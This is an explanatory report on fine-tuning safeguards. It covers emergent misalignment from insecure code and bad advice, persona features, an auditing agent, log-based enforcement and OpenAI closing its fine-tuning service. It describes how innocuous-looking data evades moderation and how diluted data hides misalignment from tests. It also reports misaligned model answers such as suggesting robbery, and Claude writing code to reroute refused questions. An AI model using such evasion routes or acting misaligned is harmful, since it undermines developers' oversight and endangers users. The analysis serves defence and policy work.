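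The 20% is a high estimate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Even those questions were open-ended, and someone asking for help with a spreadsheet would probably have seen less of the problem.

Two comparison files narrowed down the cause. The first paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it stayed normal, so fine-tuning on thousands of coding examples was not enough by itself to cause the change. The second kept the insecure answers but had users ask for insecure code for a good reason, such as teaching. Models trained on it also stayed normal on the eight questions, so the insecure code was not enough by itself either.

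Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference came from what the answers implied about the assistant. An assistant that writes flawed code at a teacher's request is doing its job, but one that puts flaws in a user's program without saying so looks malicious. The model seems to have learned to behave maliciously in general.

Some of the same researchers have since corrected the classroom result in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). They trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom file and reworded the eight questions to resemble the requests in that file. The models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never when the questions had their usual wording. Models trained on secure code gave almost none with either wording. GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, reached only 0.3%. Including a good reason in the request therefore greatly reduces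 the damage, but doesn't eliminate it in some models.

### Why checking single lines misses it

Betley and colleagues got a working model from the insecure-code job, so OpenAI's checks did not stop it. Dubiński and colleagues later submitted the same unmodified file to OpenAI's service and also got their models.

The file passes a line-by-line check because each line holds a programmer's request and some faulty code, with no hate or violence. A developer could add a check for security flaws, but a flaw in one answer is usually an honest mistake, and a company that wanted a model to recognise flaws would send thousands of them. The classroom file has the same answers as the harmful file, so a check that scored only the answers would have to accept both files or refuse both.

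The damage comes from a pattern across the file, in which the assistant harms the user in thousands of examples and never warns them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) warn that someone could send a fine-tuning service data that is incorrect but looks innocuous, and so get past safeguards that search for malicious data.

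This could also happen to a careless customer. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects besides code, including health, law and car maintenance. Every subject produced more misalignment than the code did. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, a user asked for ten quick ways to get money. The original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables, while the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

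The amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment depends on the subject. In files of 6,000 examples that mixed right and wrong answers, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code the share had to reach three quarters. If the threshold depends on the share of wrong answers rather than their number, about 250 of the clinics' 1,000 conversations would have to contain bad advice. A chain of clinics would have to be very careless to send such a file, but the threshold could be lower for other kinds of data.

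Reinforcement fine-tuning can have the same result. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

### A warning signal inside the model

The reference to a persona fits what Wang and colleagues found when they examined GPT-4o's activations, the long lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that learns to break activations into simpler parts called features. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features.

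To find the features that caused the misalignment, the researchers asked the model the same 44 questions before and after fine-tuning on bad data and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Because a feature's activity could rise during training without causing misalignment, they then artificially increased each one in the original model and checked whether the model began to give misaligned answers. Turning down the ten features with the strongest effect reduced the misalignment in the misaligned models.

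The strongest of the ten features responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a villain in a story. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice then strengthens a villainous character, because a villain would be likely to give those answers. The villain also has opinions about money and power, so the fine-tuned model expresses those too.

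Later work supports and extends this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with published weights. Turning up a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers as much as 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features become weaker in misaligned models, and that turning certain of these back up restores good behaviour. A developer that monitored only the toxic persona would miss this weakening.

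In the cases Wang and colleagues tried, the rise in the toxic-persona feature after fine-tuning separated the misaligned models from the others without error. The feature also rose clearly when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the test of misaligned behaviour. A closed service lacks this kind of early warning because it checks only the training data and the model's answers, not what happens inside the model.

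But the researchers concede that the misbehaviour was already known and easy to provoke, and that the training they examined was short and narrow. They also did not measure how often the feature becomes more active in ordinary customers' models. A publisher that fine-tuned a model on dialogue from its crime novels might well set off the alarm, because the training data would include quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI presented the signal as something that researchers could develop into an early-warning system. Its false-positive rate would have to be measured before it could be used to decide whether a customer gets a model.

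Only someone who has the weights can read this signal. OpenAI has the weights of the base model and every tuned version on its service, so it could compare them for each tuning job. The clinics could not run this check on their own assistant. If OpenAI had published the base model, anyone who tuned a copy could check it, but OpenAI would first have to obtain that copy.

### How much good data repairs the damage

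Misalignment from insecure code was easy to reduce. Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o further on secure code, and about 120 examples, 2% of the number that had caused the problem, brought misaligned answers down to 0.1%. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, bringing them down to 0.5%. The researchers caution that this applies to emergent misalignment, not to every kind of bad behaviour.

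The repair may be less complete than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation, and misaligned answers to the usual questions almost disappeared. When an added instruction made the questions look like the original coding tasks, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. That is still low, but a developer that tested the repaired model only with ordinary questions would miss the remaining misalignment.

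Diluting the insecure code with ordinary conversations hides more of the misalignment. When the code made up a fifth of the training file, almost none of GPT-4o's answers to plain questions were misaligned, but 22.3% of its answers to questions written to look like coding tasks were. OpenAI advises customers whose models fail its safety test to add better examples. A customer who follows this advice in good faith could end up with a model that passes but still misbehaves on requests that resemble the bad part of its data. The developer has the training file, so it could write test questions in the same style, which isn't possible with a single test used for every customer's model.

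### Larger models and longer training

Schreiber and Goldstein, who ran the largest replication so far, dispute how general the effect is. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, where insecure code made the model noticeably worse on deception and truthfulness. They then trained 12 models with published weights, twice each. Only two, with 671 billion and 235 billion weights, became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. The effect grew with model size. This does little to reassure operators of closed services, because their customers come for the most capable models, which tend to be large.

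They also found that misalignment came late in training, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. Stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept 93% of the learning on average. OpenAI's customers could not do this with the insecure-code file, because the service saves a copy of the model only at the end of each pass through the data, and this job made a single pass. Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut GPT-4o's learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the learned skill.

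A developer could apply that remedy itself, by lowering the default or capping the rate that customers can choose. This would make accidents rarer, but a malicious customer could train for longer unless the developer limited that too. Early stopping works less well in medicine. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, so early in training that no stopping point both avoided the misalignment and kept 90% of the learning.

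### An auditor that examines the whole job

If the harm lies in the relation between the file and the resulting model, a check has to look at both. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes such a check, an auditing agent built from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent receives the training file, the base model and the tuned model. It reads examples from the file, guesses what they might teach, and questions both models to test the guess. When it has enough evidence, it gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10 with an explanation.

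The comparison with the base model shows what the customer's training changed. Because the agent has read the file, it can also word its questions in the file's style, which Dubiński and colleagues later showed was necessary.

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 tuned models, all trained through OpenAI's service. Eight came from published methods of defeating safeguards, including the insecure-code file, and five were harmless. OpenAI's public Moderation API flagged nothing in most of the eight harmful files. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, which made 260 audits per set and over 1,400 across all the experiments. With every tool available and a limit of 1% false positives, it detected harmful tuning in 90 of 160 audits of harmful models (56.2%) and raised one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless ones.

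Looking at only one part of the job did much worse.

| What the agent could use | Harmful jobs detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| A standard test of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training file | 23.1% |
| The file, both models and the standard test | 35.6% |
| The same, with the test adapted to the file | 47.7% |
| All tools, including summaries of the whole file and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

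The rows for the standard test and the file roughly correspond to the two checks that OpenAI and Microsoft already run, although those companies use different tools. Even a capable model misses more than three quarters of these jobs if it can only read the file or only run a standard test.

The detection rate at 1% false positives is fragile because it rests on five harmless models, and one audit more or fewer changes it. With all the tools except the ability to run code, detection was only 4.2% at 1% false positives, but at 5% it was 59.5%, almost the same as with every tool. The 13-fold gap at 1% is surely too large to come from running code alone. More likely, a few harmless models got very high scores in one set of audits and not in the other, which forced the researchers to set a much higher threshold for an alarm.

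Some false alarms also had reasons behind them. One harmless file taught the model Kashmiri, a language with little training text, and the agent noticed that the tuned model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. The agent also gave high scores to a dataset about proteins and disease because it mistook the contents for false medical information. The clinics should worry about that error because the agent could make the same mistake with their data.

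### Ten malicious jobs in 10,000

A detection rate of 56.2% sounds useful, and a false-positive rate of 1% sounds small. What they mean for a developer depends on how many jobs are malicious to begin with. Suppose that customers submit 10,000 jobs and ten are malicious. The agent would catch 5.6 of the ten on average and wrongly flag 1% of the 9,990 harmless jobs, about 100. The share of flagged jobs that are actually malicious is

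$$\frac{10 \times 0.562}{10 \times 0.562 + 9{,}990 \times 0.01} = \frac{5.6}{105.5} \approx 5.3\%$$

So about one in 19 flagged jobs would be malicious. If the developer refused every flagged job, it would turn away 100 honest customers to stop five or six malicious ones, and four or five malicious models would still go into use.

| Assumption | Malicious jobs caught, of 10 | Harmless jobs flagged, of 9,990 | Flagged jobs that are malicious |
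|---|---|---|---|
| 56.2% detected, 1% false positives (measured) | 5.6 | 100 | 5.3% |
| 60.1% detected, 5% false positives (measured) | 6.0 | 500 | 1.2% |
| 56.2% detected, 0.1% false positives (invented) | 5.6 | 10 | 36% |

Lowering the threshold for an alarm is a bad tradeoff because it catches, on average, less than half an additional malicious job and flags another 400 customers. Cutting false positives to a tenth of their current rate would help far more, but nobody has shown that the agent can do this without losing detections. One false alarm in 100 audits is also compatible with a true false-positive rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, even if the audits are independent. At 5.4%, the agent would flag 540 harmless jobs.

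The number of malicious jobs is equally uncertain. If 100 in 10,000 jobs were malicious instead of ten, 36% of the flagged ones would be malicious, and refusing all flagged jobs outright might seem reasonable.

The calculation looks better if a flag leads to a closer look instead of a refusal. A reviewer choosing jobs at random would have to read about 1,000 to find a malicious one, but only about 19 of the jobs the agent flags. OpenAI's early figures imply about 900 jobs a day, so 10,000 jobs would arrive in 11 days and produce nine or ten flags a day. If each flag took an hour to review, the work would require nearly two full-time employees. The agent's written explanations would help them, and so would an appeal process for customers such as the clinics.

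Auditing the flagged jobs a second time would be cheaper than hiring reviewers. A second audit would leave about three malicious jobs and one harmless one if the agent's errors were independent, but they probably aren't. If the agent flagged a protein dataset once, it is likely to flag it again, and a malicious file that was hard to recognise the first time will still be hard to recognise.

Egler and colleagues estimated that an audit cost about $1 when the agent could only read the file and question the two models. That would add less than 1% to their average fine-tuning job, which cost $120, and about 10% to the clinics' $10 job. Auditing all 10,000 jobs would cost about $10,000, and more with the full set of tools. Egler and colleagues also had a supervising agent review ten separate audits of the same job before giving the final score. With only the file and the models, this method detected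 49.4% of the harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same access. At $1 an audit, using it on 10,000 jobs would cost more than $100,000, and the absence of false positives again rests on five harmless models.

An attacker who knew about the agent would also adapt. Egler and colleagues failed to distract it with irrelevant training data, but they expect that someone more skilled could do so, or could add text to the training file to persuade the agent that the job is safe. They conclude that the agent needs more work before a provider could rely on it. Customers would receive any malicious models it missed, and the developer could then judge those models only by how they were used.

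## Watching use and closing accounts: enforcement at OpenAI and Anthropic

After a fine-tuned model goes live, the developer can monitor what people ask it and how it answers. OpenAI records both in its abuse monitoring logs, along with the results from its classifiers, which are programs that sort text by risk. By default, it keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people.

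These logs can reveal faults that the safety test missed. A model that answers one harmful request in a thousand would almost always pass the test, but if users sent it 10,000 such requests in a month, the logs would contain about ten harmful answers. Each request also includes the tuned model's private name, so OpenAI could check whether its classifiers flag that model more often than the base model, though it doesn't mention doing so.

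If a newspaper reported that the clinics' assistant had spent a year telling diabetics to skip their insulin, OpenAI could switch the assistant off, but it could normally read only the last thirty days of conversations. OpenAI might not have noticed the fault itself, because the enforcement measures it describes are meant to catch users who seek dangerous help, not bad advice given to patients.

### From a delayed answer to a closed account

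OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Classifiers assign each request a risk level, and OpenAI's response depends on how sure it is and how long the problem lasts.

| OpenAI's action | When OpenAI takes it | Who feels it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back an answer while it runs more checks | One user may be breaking the rules | That user, briefly | The answer appears if it passes |
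| Returns an error and emails a warning | The customer's organisation repeatedly reaches a high level of risk | The customer | The requests stop, or OpenAI goes further |
| Blocks one end user | OpenAI is highly confident of a violation | That user | OpenAI cannot currently lift the block |
| Stops the organisation's access to GPT-5 | The requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days | Everyone who uses the customer's product | OpenAI gives no end date |

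A developer may also block the customer's account entirely or go to the authorities. US companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* records 15,079 such reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026.

Blocking one end user requires a way to tell users apart. OpenAI sees only the clinics' account, since every patient's question arrives from the clinics' software, so it asks customers to attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells the clinics to make this code by hashing the patient's username or email address, which turns it into a string of characters that doesn't reveal the original. The same patient must get the same code every time. A visitor who hasn't logged in can have a code for the session, but a block on that code would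 end when the visitor started another session.

If OpenAI blocks a patient's code because of their requests, every later GPT-5 request carrying that code returns an error. OpenAI leaves it to the clinics to stop the patient from opening a new account with them. The clinics have a strong reason to do this, because OpenAI can cut off the whole organisation's access after repeated violations. A malicious customer could ignore OpenAI's request or invent new codes, but the violations would still count against its own account.

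A block that OpenAI cannot lift is an example of what Leveson and Thomas call a control action that continues too long. If a patient who works in a virology laboratory loses access after asking the assistant some innocent questions, OpenAI can't restore it. The clinics could issue a new code, but OpenAI expects them not to do this for patients it has blocked correctly, and they may not know whether a particular block was a mistake.

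User identifiers are optional, but OpenAI may temporarily cut off a customer's whole organisation if the customer sends none, according to *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers OpenAI's models with the strongest hacking skills. If the customer does send them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. A customer who thinks a cutoff is a mistake can ask support to restore access before the usual seven days are up.

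### Why one flag is not enough

False flags add up here, as they do in file screening. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless requests and the clinics' assistant handled 2,000 a day, OpenAI would act against the clinics in about 75% of weeks if one flag were enough, but in only about 0.3% if it required six in a week. OpenAI doesn't publish its threshold, but it acts only after an organisation has repeatedly reached high levels of risk.

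A clinic for infectious diseases would probably get more false flags, because OpenAI currently blocks identifiers only for biology and chemistry. It singles out these fields because it treats GPT-5's reasoning model as having "High" capability in them, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). By OpenAI's definition, such a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this, but chose the classification as a precaution. Researchers with a legitimate need can apply to a special access programme, which suits a university better than a patient asking an unusual question.

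### What OpenAI states about tuned models

In a June 2026 version of *Safety checks*, OpenAI says it runs safety checks on its own models, "including all fine-tuned models". The accompanying link leads to the guide to the 13-category test, so the sentence probably refers to that test and not to monitoring of use. The current version keeps the link but omits the sentence.

OpenAI wrote its rules for live use around GPT-5, so it is unclear how they apply to tuned models. Most of the customers' models in the forum threads were versions of the older GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. OpenAI says a blocked identifier loses all access to its models, but then says the resulting error applies to GPT-5 requests. A customer with a tuned GPT-4.1 can't tell which statement applies. The model's conversations should still be logged, because OpenAI's logs cover all API features unless the customer has an exemption.

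Another kind of monitoring might catch a model with the broad change in disposition that Betley and colleagues found. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews the reasoning and actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks such as moving files) to find those that misread or exceed their instructions. But the system doesn't cover requests through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's two main text interfaces, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it covers tuned models.

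### Five biology cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the fullest account so far of what a developer can learn from its logs. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage to dating fraud. Five of the cases involve biological research that could support the development of weapons. The report doesn't mention customer fine-tuning in any of these five cases, and the researchers used Claude through ordinary subscriptions or resellers.

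The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, and although the applicants appeared to be civilians, the work was to take place at a military institute. The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic still investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from, and its developers had written software that sent sensitive questions to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

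Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. Blocking a single request would have revealed none of this activity, and without records Anthropic would have had nothing to investigate. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes the same point about models that people download and run themselves, whose developers receive no logs.

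The other four cases show how hard it is to judge research from conversations. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers had confined the work to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help. In another, a reseller's customer took about an hour to draft an entire grant application with Claude Opus 5 on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifier let this through because the research concerned weakening a virus. The last two cases involved toxins that could become medicines or weapons. The classifier mostly let these through too, as intended, because Anthropic designed it to keep knowledge of known weapons from novices.

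Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names and countries. It attributes the bans in the toxin cases to violations of its regional restrictions. Proving that someone evaded a location rule is far easier than proving what a scientist intends to do with a toxin. But Anthropic can't ban a malicious researcher on these grounds in a country where Claude is on sale. It concludes that safe access for such research will require verifying users' identities and institutions and retaining some data.

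The evidence comes only from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check it without the logs. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that closed models are easier to police. But its account includes details that embarrass the company. For example, Claude wrote much of the code for rerouting refused questions, which the platform's developer had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals.

### Bans come after the help

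Enforcement that relies on logs usually comes after the model has given some help, and closing an account doesn't take back a grant application or a piece of software that the model has already helped produce. In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, a subscriber used Claude to build a system for Mali's state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's part in the design work but didn't affect the system, because it runs on its owner's computers with a different model. OpenAI similarly warns customers that an agent may finish an action before misalignment monitoring flags it, and that stopping the request doesn't undo the action.

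Developers can check requests before answering them, as the biology classifiers and OpenAI's delayed answers do. This stops only what a classifier can recognise in a single request. Several of the people Anthropic banned had split their work into small, harmless-looking tasks. One Iranian group asked directly for malicious software ten times and was refused nine times, but it had more success when it spread the work over later, smaller sessions. Human review of the logs is slower, but a reviewer can connect related requests.

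Before a customer starts using a fine-tuned model, the developer usually has the training file, the job record and the safety test result. It could use these to decide which models to watch most closely, such as one that narrowly passed the test or one that an auditing agent flagged.

### Banned users who return

The biology platform was working again within days of the ban, and within weeks its developer was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Far larger operations also expect bans and carry on despite them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies legitimately distill their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges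 through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach alone, and this helps explain why such accounts are hard to spot. Anthropic looked for links between the accounts, such as shared payment methods, matching network addresses and synchronised traffic. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

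The later campaigns were bigger. In its September account, Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. It says Alibaba had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one group and moved its traffic to a second group when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind such accounts and act against all of its accounts together. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity and bans those who fail.

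Identity checks make it harder to open a new account, but some checks work better than others. The resellers' networks used stolen credit cards and false identities, so a card number is weak evidence of identity. Even a perfect check on the account holder does not stop someone who steals access to the account. In one of Anthropic's hacking cases, criminals spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from a legitimate company. Such a key could also give thieves access to any models the company had fine-tuned.

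Fake accounts would also weaken the earlier checks on fine-tuning. A developer can limit how often one account retries a failed safety test, but if someone made one attempt from each of twelve accounts, they would look like twelve separate customers who had each failed by chance. Asking every fine-tuning customer for proof of identity would probably be reasonable, because there are far fewer of them than chatbot users and most are businesses. The clinics, for example, already have a licence and a registered address.

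### Customers whose conversations are not kept

Some customers, often in health care or finance, have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts and answers. The clinics might well want one. The biology platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and Anthropic found that its users were still reaching Claude that way after the bans.

At OpenAI, ordinary conversations are eligible for zero retention, but training files and fine-tuning job records are not. OpenAI keeps those until the customer deletes them, so it could know what the clinics taught their assistant without being able to see what patients asked it.

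OpenAI and Anthropic have responded differently. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, even from customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that detection depends on connecting activity across time and accounts. Many customers in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic has since promised a system, due in phases from autumn 2026, that will let them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. In the meantime, it allows eligible customers to use the models internally with zero retention.

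In August 2026 OpenAI announced a way to keep its zero-retention promise. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's logging requirement the same day. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) concedes that its existing checks on zero-retention customers judge each exchange separately and that some serious risks show up only across several. In the new system, called Private Safety Processing, conversations stay in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. Automated checks look for patterns across the conversations and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem.

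Zero retention protects patients' privacy, but OpenAI's staff can't read a flagged conversation to check whether the alarm was false unless the customer shares it. An honest clinic would probably share it if it could remove the patient's details. A malicious customer would refuse, but an honest one with strict confidentiality rules might too. If a customer refused, OpenAI would have to decide with little evidence. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for specific models and customers, with written notice, if it needs to investigate a severe risk. Staff could then read conversations that the classifiers flagged.

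### End users behind a customer's product

Even when a developer stores every message, it may be unable to tell which of a customer's end users sent it. The reseller in the smallpox-family case looked like one account but served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Safety identifiers, which are codes for individual end users, are meant to address this problem, and some intermediaries now support them. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how a product that reaches several developers' models through Vercel's service can pass these codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

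Identifiers work only if the customer is honest, so they help the clinics much more than they would have helped Anthropic with that reseller. Against a dishonest reseller, the developer can only close the whole account, which also cuts off any harmless customers behind it. OpenAI also advises customers to make their users log in, and says that asking for a credit card or identity document reduces the risk further. The clinics could use their existing records for registered patients, but requiring a passport to look up opening hours would be excessive.

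### The missing figures on fine-tuning customers

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. The true share of mistaken bans probably lies between the two, because many wrongly banned people won't have appealed, and people who did appeal are more likely than the rest to have had a good case.

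Anthropic doesn't separate customers who fine-tuned a model from other customers in its enforcement total. Its fine-tuning customers came through Amazon's cloud service, so the total might not include them. OpenAI's guides to its safety checks, data retention and cybersecurity measures contain no enforcement totals. No developer appears to have published how many fine-tuning customers it has warned or banned, or how many tuned models it has switched off after they passed its tests.

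Those numbers would help settle how useful an auditing agent could be, which depends heavily on what share of jobs are malicious. OpenAI could estimate that share by reading the training files and logs of a random sample of tuned models already in use and publishing how many it had to shut down.

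## Withdrawing access: OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service, 2026 to 2027

A developer that can't tell which tuned models are harmful can still withdraw access, because it runs them all. It can ban a customer's account, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, or disable one tuned model without affecting the customer's other work. It can also retire a base model together with every version that customers have tuned from it. Finally, it can close the fine-tuning service, which stops new training but leaves existing tuned models running.

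A developer needs less information to take a broader step. OpenAI needs some reason to suspect the clinics' assistant before disabling it, but it can retire the underlying model without knowing anything about any customer. An auditing agent like the one Egler and colleagues tested would miss some malicious models and flag some harmless ones. Retiring the base model would stop every model tuned from it, malicious or harmless.

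### The closure and the retirements

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing its fine-tuning service, and from that day organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start. On July 2 it also shut out organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027. Customers' existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which it is doing on a separate schedule.

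| Date | What OpenAI ends | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | New training jobs for organisations that had never fine-tuned | Same day |
| July 2, 2026 | New training jobs for organisations with no recent use of a tuned model | 8 weeks |
| October 23, 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older text models, babbage-002 and davinci-002 | 6 months |
| January 6, 2027 | All new training jobs | 8 months |
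| January 14, 2027 | Tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 3 months |

The 60-day period under the July rule began on May 3, four days before the announcement, so a customer with a working tuned model could probably keep its access by sending that model one request by the deadline. Customers who had trained a model and put it aside were the most likely to miss this chance.

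In June 2026 OpenAI listed three models for supervised fine-tuning: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. It had already scheduled GPT-4.1 nano for removal in October, so a customer who chose it in June got less than five months of use. OpenAI will remove the other two on January 14, 2027, so a model trained on the last permitted day will run for about a week. Reinforcement fine-tuning probably ended earlier. According to a customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, it was available only for o4-mini, which OpenAI retired in October.

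In May OpenAI told customers that their tuned models would keep running until it retired the base models, which turned out to mean about eight months at most. After January 14 no model that OpenAI's guides offered for tuning will remain on its standard service. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated computing capacity to keep using a retired model. It doesn't say whether this covers tuned versions, and a chain of clinics probably couldn't afford it.

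### Did the October shutdown happen?

OpenAI's *Deprecation notice*, posted on its forum, listed all six groups of fine-tuned models that it planned to shut down on October 23. Four days after that date, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had shut down the listed versions of GPT-4 and o1. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI shut down o3-mini and o4-mini on the same day as those models. By mid-November, OpenAI had also removed the October models from its list of upcoming retirements.

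The tuned versions were very likely shut down along with their base models, but the evidence is indirect because Batista and TecAdmin name only base models. It consists of OpenAI's notice and its rule that tuned versions follow the schedule of their base model. OpenAI has made exceptions before. It retired the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024 but says it left models tuned from it untouched. In the February forum thread *Gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini family fine-tuned models failing* (2026), a user mentions one such model that had been working shortly before.

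In January 2024, by contrast, OpenAI cut off every model that customers had trained through its original fine-tuning interface. It gave them about four and a half months' notice and told them to train new models through the replacement. These cases suggest that how long a tuned model stays available depends on what OpenAI decides to keep running, not on a technical limit set by the base model's retirement.

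OpenAI can also end new fine-tuning of a base model while keeping the models already tuned from it available. It did this with babbage-002 and davinci-002 in October 2024, and customers kept their tuned versions for another two years. This would suit a developer that found that one of its models became deceptive too easily during fine-tuning. No new customers would run into the problem, and the developer could examine the existing tuned models one at a time.

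### Notice periods and the safety exception

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. Specialised variants get at least three months, and preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI may retire models sooner if "safety or compliance concerns" require it.

The exception matters because six months is too long to keep a dangerous model available. If OpenAI discovered that ordinary fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 prone to giving harmful medical advice, giving the full six months' notice would leave the clinics' assistant talking to patients throughout that time. In August 2026, OpenAI promised as much notice as reasonably possible in such a case. The November version of its policy keeps the exception but omits that promise.

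OpenAI gave three months' notice of the January retirements, from October 14 to January 14. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that this is half the promised minimum for such models and that OpenAI gave no reason. OpenAI may have relied on the safety exception without announcing it, but it retired four models on one day and recommended the same cheap replacement for all of them, which looks more like routine removal of old models. Customers had planned around the longer period, and one poster in the thread about the closure had told another to expect six months.

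OpenAI's wording has also caused confusion. The company told customers that tuned models would stop only when it "deprecated" the base model. Elsewhere it defines a deprecated model as one whose retirement it has announced but which still works until its shutdown date. Read literally, the sentence would have ended every tuned GPT-4.1 on October 14, the day of the announcement, rather than January 14. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) describes a second source of confusion. OpenAI had left an old assurance on the same page that tuned models "are not affected". That sentence applied to earlier retirements, but a customer who searched the page for fine-tuning could easily have taken it as current.

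### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than their predecessors, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that fewer uses therefore require fine-tuning. OpenAI didn't mention misuse or safety, and its public timetable gives no reasons for the closure.

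OpenAI's reasons for retiring old models are similarly ordinary. It says it retires them as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, which is the closest it comes to giving a safety reason. For the October group, it said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. A customer who posted an extract from the email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* thought OpenAI might be saving money, and a poster in the thread about the closure thought it was short of computing power. Both are guesses, but they are plausible because every old base model takes up servers that could run a newer one.

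The order in which OpenAI closed the service fits a commercial decision. It cut off new customers first, then inactive ones, and active ones last, as a company would to wind down a product without upsetting paying customers. A company worried about tuned models already in use would have had more reason to start with those, but OpenAI let them keep running.

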